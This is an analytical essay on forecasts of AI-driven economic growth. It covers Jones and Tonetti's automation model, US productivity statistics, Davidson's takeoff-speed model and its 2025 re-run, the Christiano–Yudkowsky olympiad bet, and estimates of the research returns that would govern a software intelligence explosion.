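A single calculation shows how far apart these views are. Suppose machines do their own tasks at unlimited speed, so that only people's tasks limit output. If people do a share *h* of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution is σ, output per person is proportional to

h^(−1/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0.2, the value Jones and Tonetti use, output grows 2.5% a year if people's share of tasks shrinks by 2% a year, roughly the historical rate. The share has to shrink by 9% a year for 13% growth and by 19% a year for 30% growth. These figures assume unlimited machines, so in practice the share would have to shrink faster.

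In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti ran two scenarios. If AI continues the automation of the past seventy years, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite, but not until around 2060. McCluskey, on Bayesian Investor, reports that growth in this faster scenario is 13% in 2040, and expects at least 30% by then. By the formula above, the economy would have to automate 9% of its remaining tasks each year to grow at 13%, and 19% to grow at 30%. Both rates of automation are several times faster than any in the historical record.

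Jones and Tonetti's numbers have changed considerably. The January draft, which included a warning that they would change, projected output only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than if growth had stayed constant, but growth eventually rose to at least 5% a year in every scenario. In that draft, machines' productivity grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people's, compared with at least 3 points in the March draft.

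In that draft, Jones and Tonetti compared a future in which machines eventually do everything, one in which people keep a few tasks forever, and one in between. Growth explodes in the first and eventually falls back to a slow rate in the second, yet output per person is remarkably similar in all three for 75 years. If that is right, growth statistics from the 2020s are almost useless for predicting whether growth will eventually explode.

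Coey thinks the model leaves out the part that AI optimists care about, and suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment in AI. This would directly relieve the main drag on growth, the slow growth of human labour, and bring the model much closer to Erdil and Besiroglu's. But digital workers help only with tasks they can do, so the model's results would still depend on how quickly AI learns the remaining ones. Coey also points out that the model doesn't treat ideas that improve AI separately, so it can't represent AI speeding up its own development.

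### What the official figures can detect

US economic growth has been nowhere near explosive so far. *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), the annual release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that TFP in private businesses outside farming rose 0.8% in 2025, after 1.5% in 2024. Labour productivity rose 2.2%, after 3.0% the year before. This doesn't refute any of the explosive models, because in each of them growth accelerates only after automation is nearly complete. The claims that AI is already raising growth are easier to check.

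In February 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI's effect was already visible in US productivity data. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that productivity rose about 2.7% that year, nearly double the average of the past decade. The official figure, published a month later for a slightly different set of businesses, was 2.2%. The half-point gap between the two figures is seven times the yearly effect estimated by Acemoglu and most of the one estimated by Aghion and Bunel.

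Quarterly figures are even noisier. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026, then revised that to 0.3% (Quartz, 2026). For the third quarter, it reported growth of 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Third-quarter productivity was up an ordinary 2.1% from a year earlier (BLS, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

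The longer trend is more encouraging but hard to interpret. BLS (2026) puts labour productivity growth at 2.1% a year from late 2019 to mid-2026, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle. But 2.1% is also the average since 1947, and the improvement began three years before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson has bet that growth in the 2020s will average 1.8%, and on these numbers he is likely to win. In geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Daniel Rock, a colleague who also expects him to win, says that the AI now affecting the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up. A win would therefore be weak evidence about generative AI's effect on productivity.

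There are other explanations for the recent productivity gains. The Economist attributes some of them to tighter immigration policy and a fall in temporary employment, both of which remove lower-productivity jobs from the average. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares the present with the internet boom, when output grew about 5% a year against a norm of 3%. Output grew 2.6% in 2025. AI investment does not stand out in the productivity accounts either. Capital per hour of work added 0.9 points to labour productivity growth in 2025, down from 1.1 in 2024. The contribution of information-processing equipment, which includes servers, shrank in both 2023 and 2024, the latest year with detailed data, though much of the data-centre spending came later.

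The smaller AI's effect on TFP growth, the more years of data economists need to detect it, because growth varies from year to year. *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a series from the Federal Reserve's data service FRED, gives yearly TFP growth of 3.9%, −1.1%, 1.6%, 1.5% and 0.8% from 2021 to 2025, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Detecting an effect of *x* percentage points at two standard errors takes about (2 × 1.8 / *x*)² years, even if economists knew exactly how fast TFP would have grown without AI.

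| Claim | Extra TFP growth, points a year | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | about 3,000 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 28 |
| Anthropic | 1.1 | 11 |
| Growth of 13% or more | over 10 | less than 1 |

The pandemic inflates the noise in those five years. If the noise were half as large, each figure in the last column would fall to a quarter of its value, so Aghion and Bunel's effect would be detectable in seven years and Anthropic's in about three, while Acemoglu's would still take centuries. The official data can therefore rule out double-digit growth today and might identify an effect of one percentage point a year by the end of the decade. Federal Reserve researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) say that booms are usually obvious only with hindsight.

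Company revenue is a much more sensitive measure because it starts small and grows fast. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, so it may not last. Todd likes revenue as a benchmark because it is hard to game.

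Revenue doesn't measure productivity, since a customer may pay for AI and get little from it, or save far more than the price. But revenue equal to 0.1% of GDP that grows 4.7-fold a year reaches 10% of GDP in three years, and at 3.2-fold it takes four. Before then, either revenue growth slows sharply or AI becomes one of the largest sectors in the economy, with effects too large to be hidden by statistical noise. Of all the data in this area, revenue is the most likely to show before 2030 whether the modest or the explosive forecasts are right.

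### Whether organisations set the pace

Experiments keep finding large savings on single tasks, but national figures show little sign of them. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, gives one reason: people in experiments are often told to use the tool and trained to use it well, while workers in ordinary jobs may not be. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 executives, found that more than half of firms had invested in AI but that many smaller ones were only beginning. The executives reported productivity gains that varied by sector.

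Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan generalize from this lag in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think the speed of its effects will depend more on how fast people and institutions change than on what the models can do. They also see AI advancing much faster on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones.

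Electricity and computers are good precedents for AI. Aghion and Bunel describe how factories installed electric power but kept the layout of the water-powered mill, with every machine along one central shaft. The gains came only in the 1910s, about thirty years after the invention, once each machine had its own small motor and managers could rearrange the floor into assembly lines. Annual productivity growth in Europe then rose by 1.3 percentage points. The computer wave of the late 1990s added 0.8 points in the United States. Both boosts faded once the technology had spread.

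Critics of slow-adoption arguments reply that adoption is faster this time. If the share of workers using AI keeps rising by ten points a year, it will pass 90% by the end of 2030. They add that some organisations change quickly when they want to. The software company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to double their output and handed much of its code review to AI within ten months. Coey's digital workers are a more serious objection, because an AI that could take on a whole job, as a new employee does, would require firms to reorganise much less than the electric motor did. Firms set up around such workers from the start would not need to reorganise at all. The strength of this objection depends on how well AI handles open-ended tasks, where Kapoor and his co-authors say it lags.

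Another weakness is that the argument fits any outcome, since organisations can be said to have adapted if productivity rises and not to have adapted yet if it doesn't. It can be tested against the account based on hard tasks, because they imply different outcomes if AI stops improving. If slow adoption is what limits productivity, it should keep rising for years as firms learn to use the AI they already have, but if hard tasks are the limit, most of the gains should stop soon after AI stops improving. Within firms, there is already weak evidence for slow adoption. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output much more in newer code repositories than in older ones, although the tools were the same. But older code is also harder to work on, so hard tasks may explain some of that gap.

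## How quickly partial automation becomes full automation

Forecasts of AI-driven growth differ mainly over how fast AI takes over the tasks that people still do. Takeoff is the period between AI that can do a modest share of tasks and AI that can do all of them, while a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given capability. Two forecasters who both expect full automation in 2035 have the same timeline, but if one expects AI to be able to do 20% of tasks in 2025 and the other in 2034, the first expects a ten-year takeoff and the second a one-year takeoff. A short takeoff leaves governments and safety researchers little time to learn from partly capable systems.

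Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes what AI could do from what it is actually used for. Regulation or slow-moving firms could delay AI's effects for decades after the technology is ready. Davidson guessed that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years, but that firms would take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of tasks to using it for 95%. His model covers only the three-year interval.

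### Distance divided by speed

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson calculated the length of takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the gap in effective compute between training an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and training one that can do all of them. His best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, the first would take 10³² FLOP and the second 10³⁶, a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

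Davidson acknowledged that the evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude in training compute between partial and full automation was weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which gives five orders of magnitude. Language models seemed likely to solve some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less training compute than others. Brain size suggested a smaller gap. Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points, so "extrapolating heroically", as he put it, a brain ten times larger would add 120 points. That might correspond to only one or two orders of magnitude of training compute.

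To estimate takeoff speed, Davidson first assumed that AI gives no help. Under that assumption, developers can raise effective compute about fivefold a year while they devote a growing share of the world's AI chips to their largest training run, and about 2.5-fold a year once that share stops rising. His estimate changed several times as he added detail.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
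| Four orders of magnitude, with growth from human investment only | 8 |
| The same in the full simulation, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| Full simulation, with AI's help | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 2.9 |

Davidson discarded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. A low requirement for full automation implies this when the gap between the requirements for partial and full automation is wide, so the median gap among the remaining combinations fell to 3.3 orders of magnitude. He also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work. The middle 80% of simulations gave takeoffs lasting 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson's personal range was wider, from 0.3 to 20 years, because he added some chance of a sudden leap and some chance of practical delays.

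### How AI speeds up its own arrival

Partial automation shortens takeoff through its effects on research, economic output and investment. If AI automates a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − x). If AI also does its own tasks in unlimited quantity, the factor is up to 1/(1 − x)³ under Davidson's central assumption. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies research output by 1.25 to 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by 4 to 64.

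The cube corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two thirds, which is higher than economists have since estimated from software. At Kwa's minimum of 0.5, automating half of all tasks yields at most a 4-fold gain, and at the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, at most a 2.5-fold gain. If those values also hold for AI research, Davidson overstated the speedup from half-automated research. The difference disappears at the end of takeoff, when no human tasks are left to slow the others down.

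In Davidson's model, spending on AI chips and research grows much faster after a "wake-up", the moment when AI can automate 6% of tasks and investors see its value. Alexander noted in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten) that the investment boom had not begun when Davidson published in January 2023. It began soon afterwards, although Davidson estimated that AI could automate less than 1% of tasks that year. Investors evidently responded to what they expected AI to do, so the model was wrong to base the trigger on what AI could already do.

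### The curve from compute to tasks

To set thresholds for the tasks between the easiest and the hardest, the code for Davidson's model takes the compute for full automation and the size of the gap, places thresholds at fixed fractions of the gap, and connects them with straight lines on a logarithmic scale. The middle column below gives the thresholds for Davidson's best guess, in FLOP at 2020 efficiency. The right-hand column gives the thresholds if a forecaster raises the compute needed for the hardest tasks a thousandfold but leaves the figure for 20% unchanged.

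| Share of cognitive tasks | Best guess | Hardest tasks need 1,000 times more |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |

Making the last tasks harder to automate makes the first ones easier, because the code stretches the whole curve around the 20% point. In the simulation, wake-up then arrives about two and a half years earlier. But learning that running a company is harder to automate than expected is no reason to think drafting emails is easier. Davidson chose the curve's shape partly for convenience. He wrote that he expected the range from 1% to 20% to be at least as wide as the range from 20% to 100%, but the code makes it about half as wide. Correcting that alone brings full automation forward by about two years.

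The same part of the model produces one of Davidson's best-known conclusions, that a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner if the compute needed for it is fixed. A wider gap means that useful but limited AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if nothing else changes when the gap widens. Critics pointed out that the obstacles that make the later tasks hard to automate might also make it harder to substitute AI's work for people's in research. When they widened the gap to seven orders of magnitude, lowered the elasticity and removed AI's ability to make up for less training by thinking longer, full automation came later.

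### The 2025 re-run, change by change

John Crox re-ran the model with different growth rates and a different estimate of how much compute full automation needs. The results show how much each change contributes.

| Version of the best-guess run | Compute for full automation | Yearly growth in effective compute | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings on the website | 10³⁶ | 2.5-fold | 2040 |
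| Epoch AI's growth rates only | 10³⁶ | 12-fold | late 2034 |
| New compute requirement only | 2 × 10³² | 2.5-fold | 2032 |
| Both | 2 × 10³² | 12-fold | late 2028 |

The two changes save about six and eight years on their own but about twelve together, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed.

Alexander's retrospective in Astral Codex Ten gives 2043 as Davidson's original date for full automation, while Crox starts from 2040. Both are correct but come from different calculations. The median of Davidson's 10,000 simulations was 2043. His single best-guess run gave 2044, or about five years earlier if AI could make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer when it answers, as the website's default settings assume. Alexander's newer date of 2030 is roughly the average of three scenarios, in which AI reaches full automation by the end of 2026 (a few weeks from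 now), in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. On a like-for-like basis, the re-run moved the best guess from 2040 to late 2028.

Alexander concludes that correcting two parameters, the growth of compute and algorithmic progress, would have given a forecast that looked prescient six years later. In the re-run, those corrections alone move the forecast only to 2034. The rest of the shift comes from a judgement by Crox, who assumed that the best models of late 2024, such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that training them took about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. His version of the automation curve puts full automation at 2 × 10³² FLOP, a little over five orders of magnitude higher. Davidson had taken a figure of 10³⁶ from the biological anchors, which Crox's estimate does not use.

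Crox supported the 2.5% with a METR test in which those models did about as well as human researchers given four hours. He also checked whether 1% was plausible by asking what AI tools were worth to a researcher earning $500,000 a year, and thought $500 a month, about 1% of that salary, was if anything low. This is a fair test of whether the tools are useful, but a researcher might pay that much for faster searching and autocomplete that don't replace any complete task. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

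Faster growth also shortens takeoff. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth in Epoch AI's data, developers would cross four orders of magnitude in just under four years with no help from AI. That is half the time in Davidson's simplest calculation. He estimated that AI's help makes the crossing about 2.5 times faster, which would reduce it to about a year and a half. For a gap of eight orders of magnitude, the same calculation gives a little over three years.

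### What share of tasks can AI do in 2026?

Davidson defines takeoff as starting at 20% automation, and in Crox's central scenario AI passes 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026. Nobody can reliably check either figure. To do so, researchers would need a list of every cognitive task in the economy, the wages people earned from each in 2020, and a judgement of whether a firm could profitably hand each task to AI within a year.

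The closest substitutes are economists' estimates of how much of the economy AI could profitably take on. Acemoglu's is 4.6%, while Aghion and Bunel's inputs give 30%, or 54% at the top of their range. These estimates should exceed Davidson's share for today, because they look ten years ahead and include tasks that AI merely speeds up. They range from well below the share at which takeoff starts to well above it. Takeoff might not have started by the early 2030s if Acemoglu is right, but it has started if the high estimates are right and AI can already take on most of that work.

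Weighting tasks by recent wages also causes problems. People spend less on a task once it becomes cheap, so this method gives little weight to work that computers have already taken over, such as routine translation. Davidson suggested raising the compute requirement to cover tasks that do not exist yet, but the requirement then depends on which jobs exist when AI reaches it, which is part of what the model is meant to predict.

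Automation would be easier to measure in AI research alone, which takes place in a few companies that record most of what their staff do and have begun to publish estimates of AI's share of the work. But Davidson's three-year median is for the whole economy. His median for software and hardware research alone was 4.3 years. It is longer because in many of his simulations AI has already automated much of that research by the time it can do 20% of all work, so the period starts earlier.

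### What reviewers made of the model

A commenter on Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, called it "(unfortunately)" still the best model of AI takeoff. Reviewers agreed about the effort but not about which way the model erred.

Davidson asked one reviewer for a written assessment, published as *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer's most serious objection was that much of Davidson's evidence for the gap between partial and full automation compares weak and strong performance in a single field, such as Go, while the gap depends on how much harder the hardest *kind* of work is than the easiest. Most of the remaining evidence sets only a minimum. If brain size implies a gap of at least one or two orders of magnitude and benchmarks imply at least four, the gap is at least four, and averaging the two gives a number below that minimum.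 Some tasks might also need a kind of training that requires another four orders of magnitude, which could push the total beyond eight.

The reviewer also doubted that better algorithms multiply compute by a fixed factor. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the advantage of Transformers over older networks grows with scale. If that growth continued, switching to Transformers would be worth about 150 times more at 10³⁶ FLOP than at 10²⁴, and three such advances would add a factor of several million that Davidson did not count. This error makes the model's predicted progress too slow, whereas the error in the gap makes its predicted takeoff too fast.

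The reviewer thought the model would most likely fail because of a trick like chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning, that "pushes us rapidly over the finish line" within a few years. OpenAI's o1 was an advance of almost exactly this kind, but it did not bring full automation. The reviewer also asked for validation, such as starting the model in 2012 and comparing its output with what happened over the following decade. Crox's re-run is the closest anyone has come to this, but it replaced the model's inputs instead of scoring a prediction.

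Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* gave five reasons to expect later dates. Three of them have held up poorly. Kannegieter expected AI-written text to degrade training data, but developers found other sources and models kept improving. He argued that 2020-style models could not reason abstractly without new breakthroughs. This is hard to reconcile with their later results in mathematics, though he could reply that reinforcement learning on reasoning was one of those breakthroughs. He also thought that AI would add less to GDP than Davidson assumed, leaving less money for research, but investors funded the research without waiting for GDP to grow.

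His warning about Taiwan, which makes most of the chips AI depends on, still applies. He cited a 2023 survey in which scholars of international relations put the chance of a Chinese attack within a year at about 24%. No attack came, but he estimated that an invasion would delay progress by about 20 months, and Davidson's model doesn't include that possibility.

The fifth argument drew the most discussion. Davidson assumed that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number multiplies output by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. Kannegieter thought rivalry between companies and countries made the duplication much worse and tried an exponent of 0.1. With that value, doubling the number of researchers barely raises output, and full automation moves from 2040 to 2045. One commenter replied that secretive competitors are normal in research and that the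 delay is only two or three years with other settings. The commenter also argued that the penalty does not fit what AI does, because if AI takes over the coding and every researcher works twice as fast, there are no additional researchers to duplicate work. Another pointed out that copies of an AI can share what they learn perfectly. Kannegieter answered that Microsoft's copies would not share with Google's. The objection about faster researchers is stronger, since it applies to most of what AI does in laboratories today.

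Davidson himself listed further limits of his model, including its rough assumptions about investment. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, reviewing Epoch AI's GATE model, thought it handled the loop from AI earnings to new chip factories better than Davidson's did.

### Gradual or sudden

In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed a test that doesn't require a list of tasks. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. If he is right, AI will unmistakably change the economy while it is still worse than people at many things, giving people clear warning before full automation.

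Davidson measured takeoff speed by dividing the length of one doubling of world output by the length of the next. He called a takeoff slow if these ratios stay at 2 or below and fast if any reaches 4. In his historical data, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 2.7, and every ratio since has been below 2. Starting from the recent doubling time of 19 years, the first one-year doubling would come after about 18 years if the ratio were always 2, and after about six years if it were always 4. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by some just under 2.

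Yudkowsky expected a new kind of method to overtake the current ones, and predicted that ability would jump too fast for the economy to register the intermediate stages. In a written debate in 2021 between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI safety writer Rob Bensinger explained the intuition behind this view. He argued that an algorithm that can reason about science as well as people without enormous compute is either within reach or not, and that the small effect of most past innovations is little evidence about which. Christiano's side relied on the historical record. One dispute was about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating how big a jump it was, and asked whether neural networks would even stand out on a graph of chess programs' strength over time.

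Davidson's main contribution to this dispute is the point that smooth progress can still be fast. Every quantity in his model rises continuously, yet a tenth of the simulations go from partial to full automation in less than ten months. He gave only about a 6% chance to a discontinuity around the human level, which he defined as a jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress.

The closest thing to a jump so far was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* counts as the kind of new method Yudkowsky meant. A commenter there estimated that they delivered about two years of progress almost for free, but argued that this could not be repeated indefinitely because long reasoning soon costs more than paying a person. Two years is far short of Davidson's ten, and developers spread the gain over several generations of models. The record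 since 2020 therefore fits Christiano's picture better than Yudkowsky's, although it would presumably look the same just before a jump.

World output has not begun to accelerate, so Christiano's prediction is untested, but it conflicts with the faster forecasts. Suppose full automation came in late 2028 and output first doubled within a single year in 2029. For output to double over the preceding four years, it would have to grow about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028, assuming 3% growth in both 2025 and 2026. Unless the effects on output lag well behind the technology, forecasters who accept Crox's central date should expect Christiano's prediction to fail.

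### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find anything to bet on because they had similar expectations for the next few years. In late 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems and about 8% win gold. Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that he put the chance of an AI reaching gold by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

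The stake was reputation. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, meaning observers should double the weight they gave his judgement relative to Christiano's. A commenter on the post calculated that, in money terms, if each man started with 1,000 units, Christiano would be risking about 333 to win 37.

In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) of Google DeepMind announced the result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), both systems got 35 points out of 42 and solved every problem except the sixth. On the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano acknowledged confusion over whether the bet's deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year, but gold at the 2025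 contest met both deadlines.

Yudkowsky won, but both men had thought the event unlikely, so the result is about one bit of evidence. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on how fast AI improves at mathematics. The result is much weaker evidence about takeoff, because the bet concerned a date, and fast but steady progress would reach gold by 2025 as surely as a jump would. Christiano had written in advance that losing might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which is a change in his timeline.

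## Whether automated AI research can keep accelerating by itself

Davidson's model stops when AI can do every task, but AI would keep improving after that. If AI systems do all the research, better software gives their developer more or better researchers, who then improve the software again. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Most recent work concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating through better software alone while the stock of chips stays fixed. The reason for this focus, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), is that a developer can put better software to work almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

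Full automation would cause a large jump in research effort even without a feedback loop. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on research that takes a person eight hours. That is enough to run 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level AI needs no more compute than today's models. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. It is harder to tell whether progress would keep accelerating after that jump or gradually slow down.

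### The condition for acceleration

Most models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the same one that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker adapted to forecast time horizons:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if twice the effort produces twice the progress, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. β again measures how much harder new ideas become to find. On fixed chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Substituting that into the equation gives

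growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Modellers usually state the condition for speeding up as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. When λ is 1, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

When λ is 1, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, and the workforce is twice as large. If r is 0.8, the research needed rises 2.4-fold each time, so each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. If r is 1, the research needed doubles, which the larger workforce exactly offsets, so the doubling time stays the same. If r is 1.5, the research needed rises only 1.6-fold, so each doubling takes 21% less time. If the first doubling takes six months, the doubling times are as follows.

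| Doubling of software | Months at r = 0.8 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 7.1 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Third | 8.5 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Fourth | 10.1 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Fifth | 12.0 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Total for ten doublings | 148 | 60 | 26 |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. Even at 0.8, this happens in just over 12 years, so a loop that slows down can still produce a great deal of progress. At 1.5, the equation gives infinitely many doublings, and so infinitely efficient software, within 29 months.

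### Acceleration without infinity

Nobody expects software to become infinite, but it matters where the equation stops being accurate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the infinity is partly a product of the equation's form. When the speed of progress is a power of A, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a definite date. (Ord writes the condition for such growth as 1 + λ − β > 1, which is equivalent.) If progress is instead proportional to A × log A, software grows faster than any exponential but is finite on every date. That could happen if AI researchers learned from one another, so that each became slightly more productive as their number grew.

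Ord's larger point is that improvement comes in steps. In each pass, a developer designs a system, trains it and sets it to work on the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Infinite growth by a given date requires infinitely many passes, so the generation times must add up to a finite total. Passes that take a year, half a year, a quarter and so on add up to two years, but the total for passes that take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on grows without limit. Passes that shorten this slowly can't produce infinite growth by any date, however large the improvement per pass.

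Generation times probably can't shrink towards zero. Large training runs now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Some loops are much faster, such as an AI rewriting the program that organises its own work, but Ord expects those to soon stop producing gains if the underlying model stays the same. He thinks a plausible explosion would accelerate while generation times fell, grow exponentially at a very fast rate once those times reached their minimum, and level off as software approached its limits.

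Progress would still be fast with a minimum time per pass. If each pass doubled software and could not take less than a month, the column for r = 1.5 would be accurate for eight doublings, after which software would improve 4,096-fold a year. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

The analysis also implies that no measurement over a finite period can show whether growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on the whole future path. Growth that rose from 10% to 20% to 30% a month would look explosive, but it would never reach infinity even if the pattern continued forever. The choice of measure matters too. METR's time horizon could become infinite just because an AI had become perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, even if it were not as capable as a person at everything else.

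### Estimates of r from past research

Researchers estimate r from the period in which people did the research. If software improved at a steady rate, Jones's equation implies that

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If software doubled every year while research effort doubled every two years, r would be 2.

Eth and Davidson, in their report for Forethought, compared how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows in several areas of computing, measuring effort by the number of human researchers in each field. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI had found that the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance halved every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. Eth and Davidson concluded that software probably improves faster than research effort grows. Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4.

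In the Epoch AI article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of published papers instead, which gives more weight to productive researchers. Their central estimates for three subfields of AI were between 1.2 and 1.9. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated 1.2 from image recognition and thought an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one.

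| Field | Who estimated it | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

Only the language-model range lies wholly above 1. Ho and Whitfill's range for reinforcement learning, 0.4 to 2.7, also includes both outcomes.

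Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how fast progress would accelerate. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central values of λ and β across the three subfields, which gives 1.40 and 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, and modellers normally assume they make less than twice as much. With the same r but a λ of 1, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on λ.

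The estimates of r are less reliable than their precision suggests. Ho and Whitfill's counts of papers leave out work in neighbouring fields such as computer vision, where the residual connections used in the Transformer were largely developed. They suspect that research effort has grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, in which case counting university research would raise r. The estimates also use the compute needed to train a model, but the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to use one. Jones built the equation for economies that grow a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that multiplies many times over in months.

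One commenter on Ho and Whitfill's article thought researchers should study the real tasks AI must take over and the obstacles to doing so, such as the need for large amounts of data, rather than r. Aggregate estimates of r assume full automation, so they don't address these obstacles.

### How much of r came from more compute

Research effort and training compute grew together over the period these estimates cover. Some algorithms, including the Transformer, save more compute in larger training runs, so part of the measured improvement in software came from larger training runs. A software intelligence explosion would not get this boost from growing compute.

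Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this inflates r and illustrates the effect with invented numbers. In the example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so it reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. If its chips had stayed fixed, the company would have used the new methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching that smaller model with the old methods might take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain.

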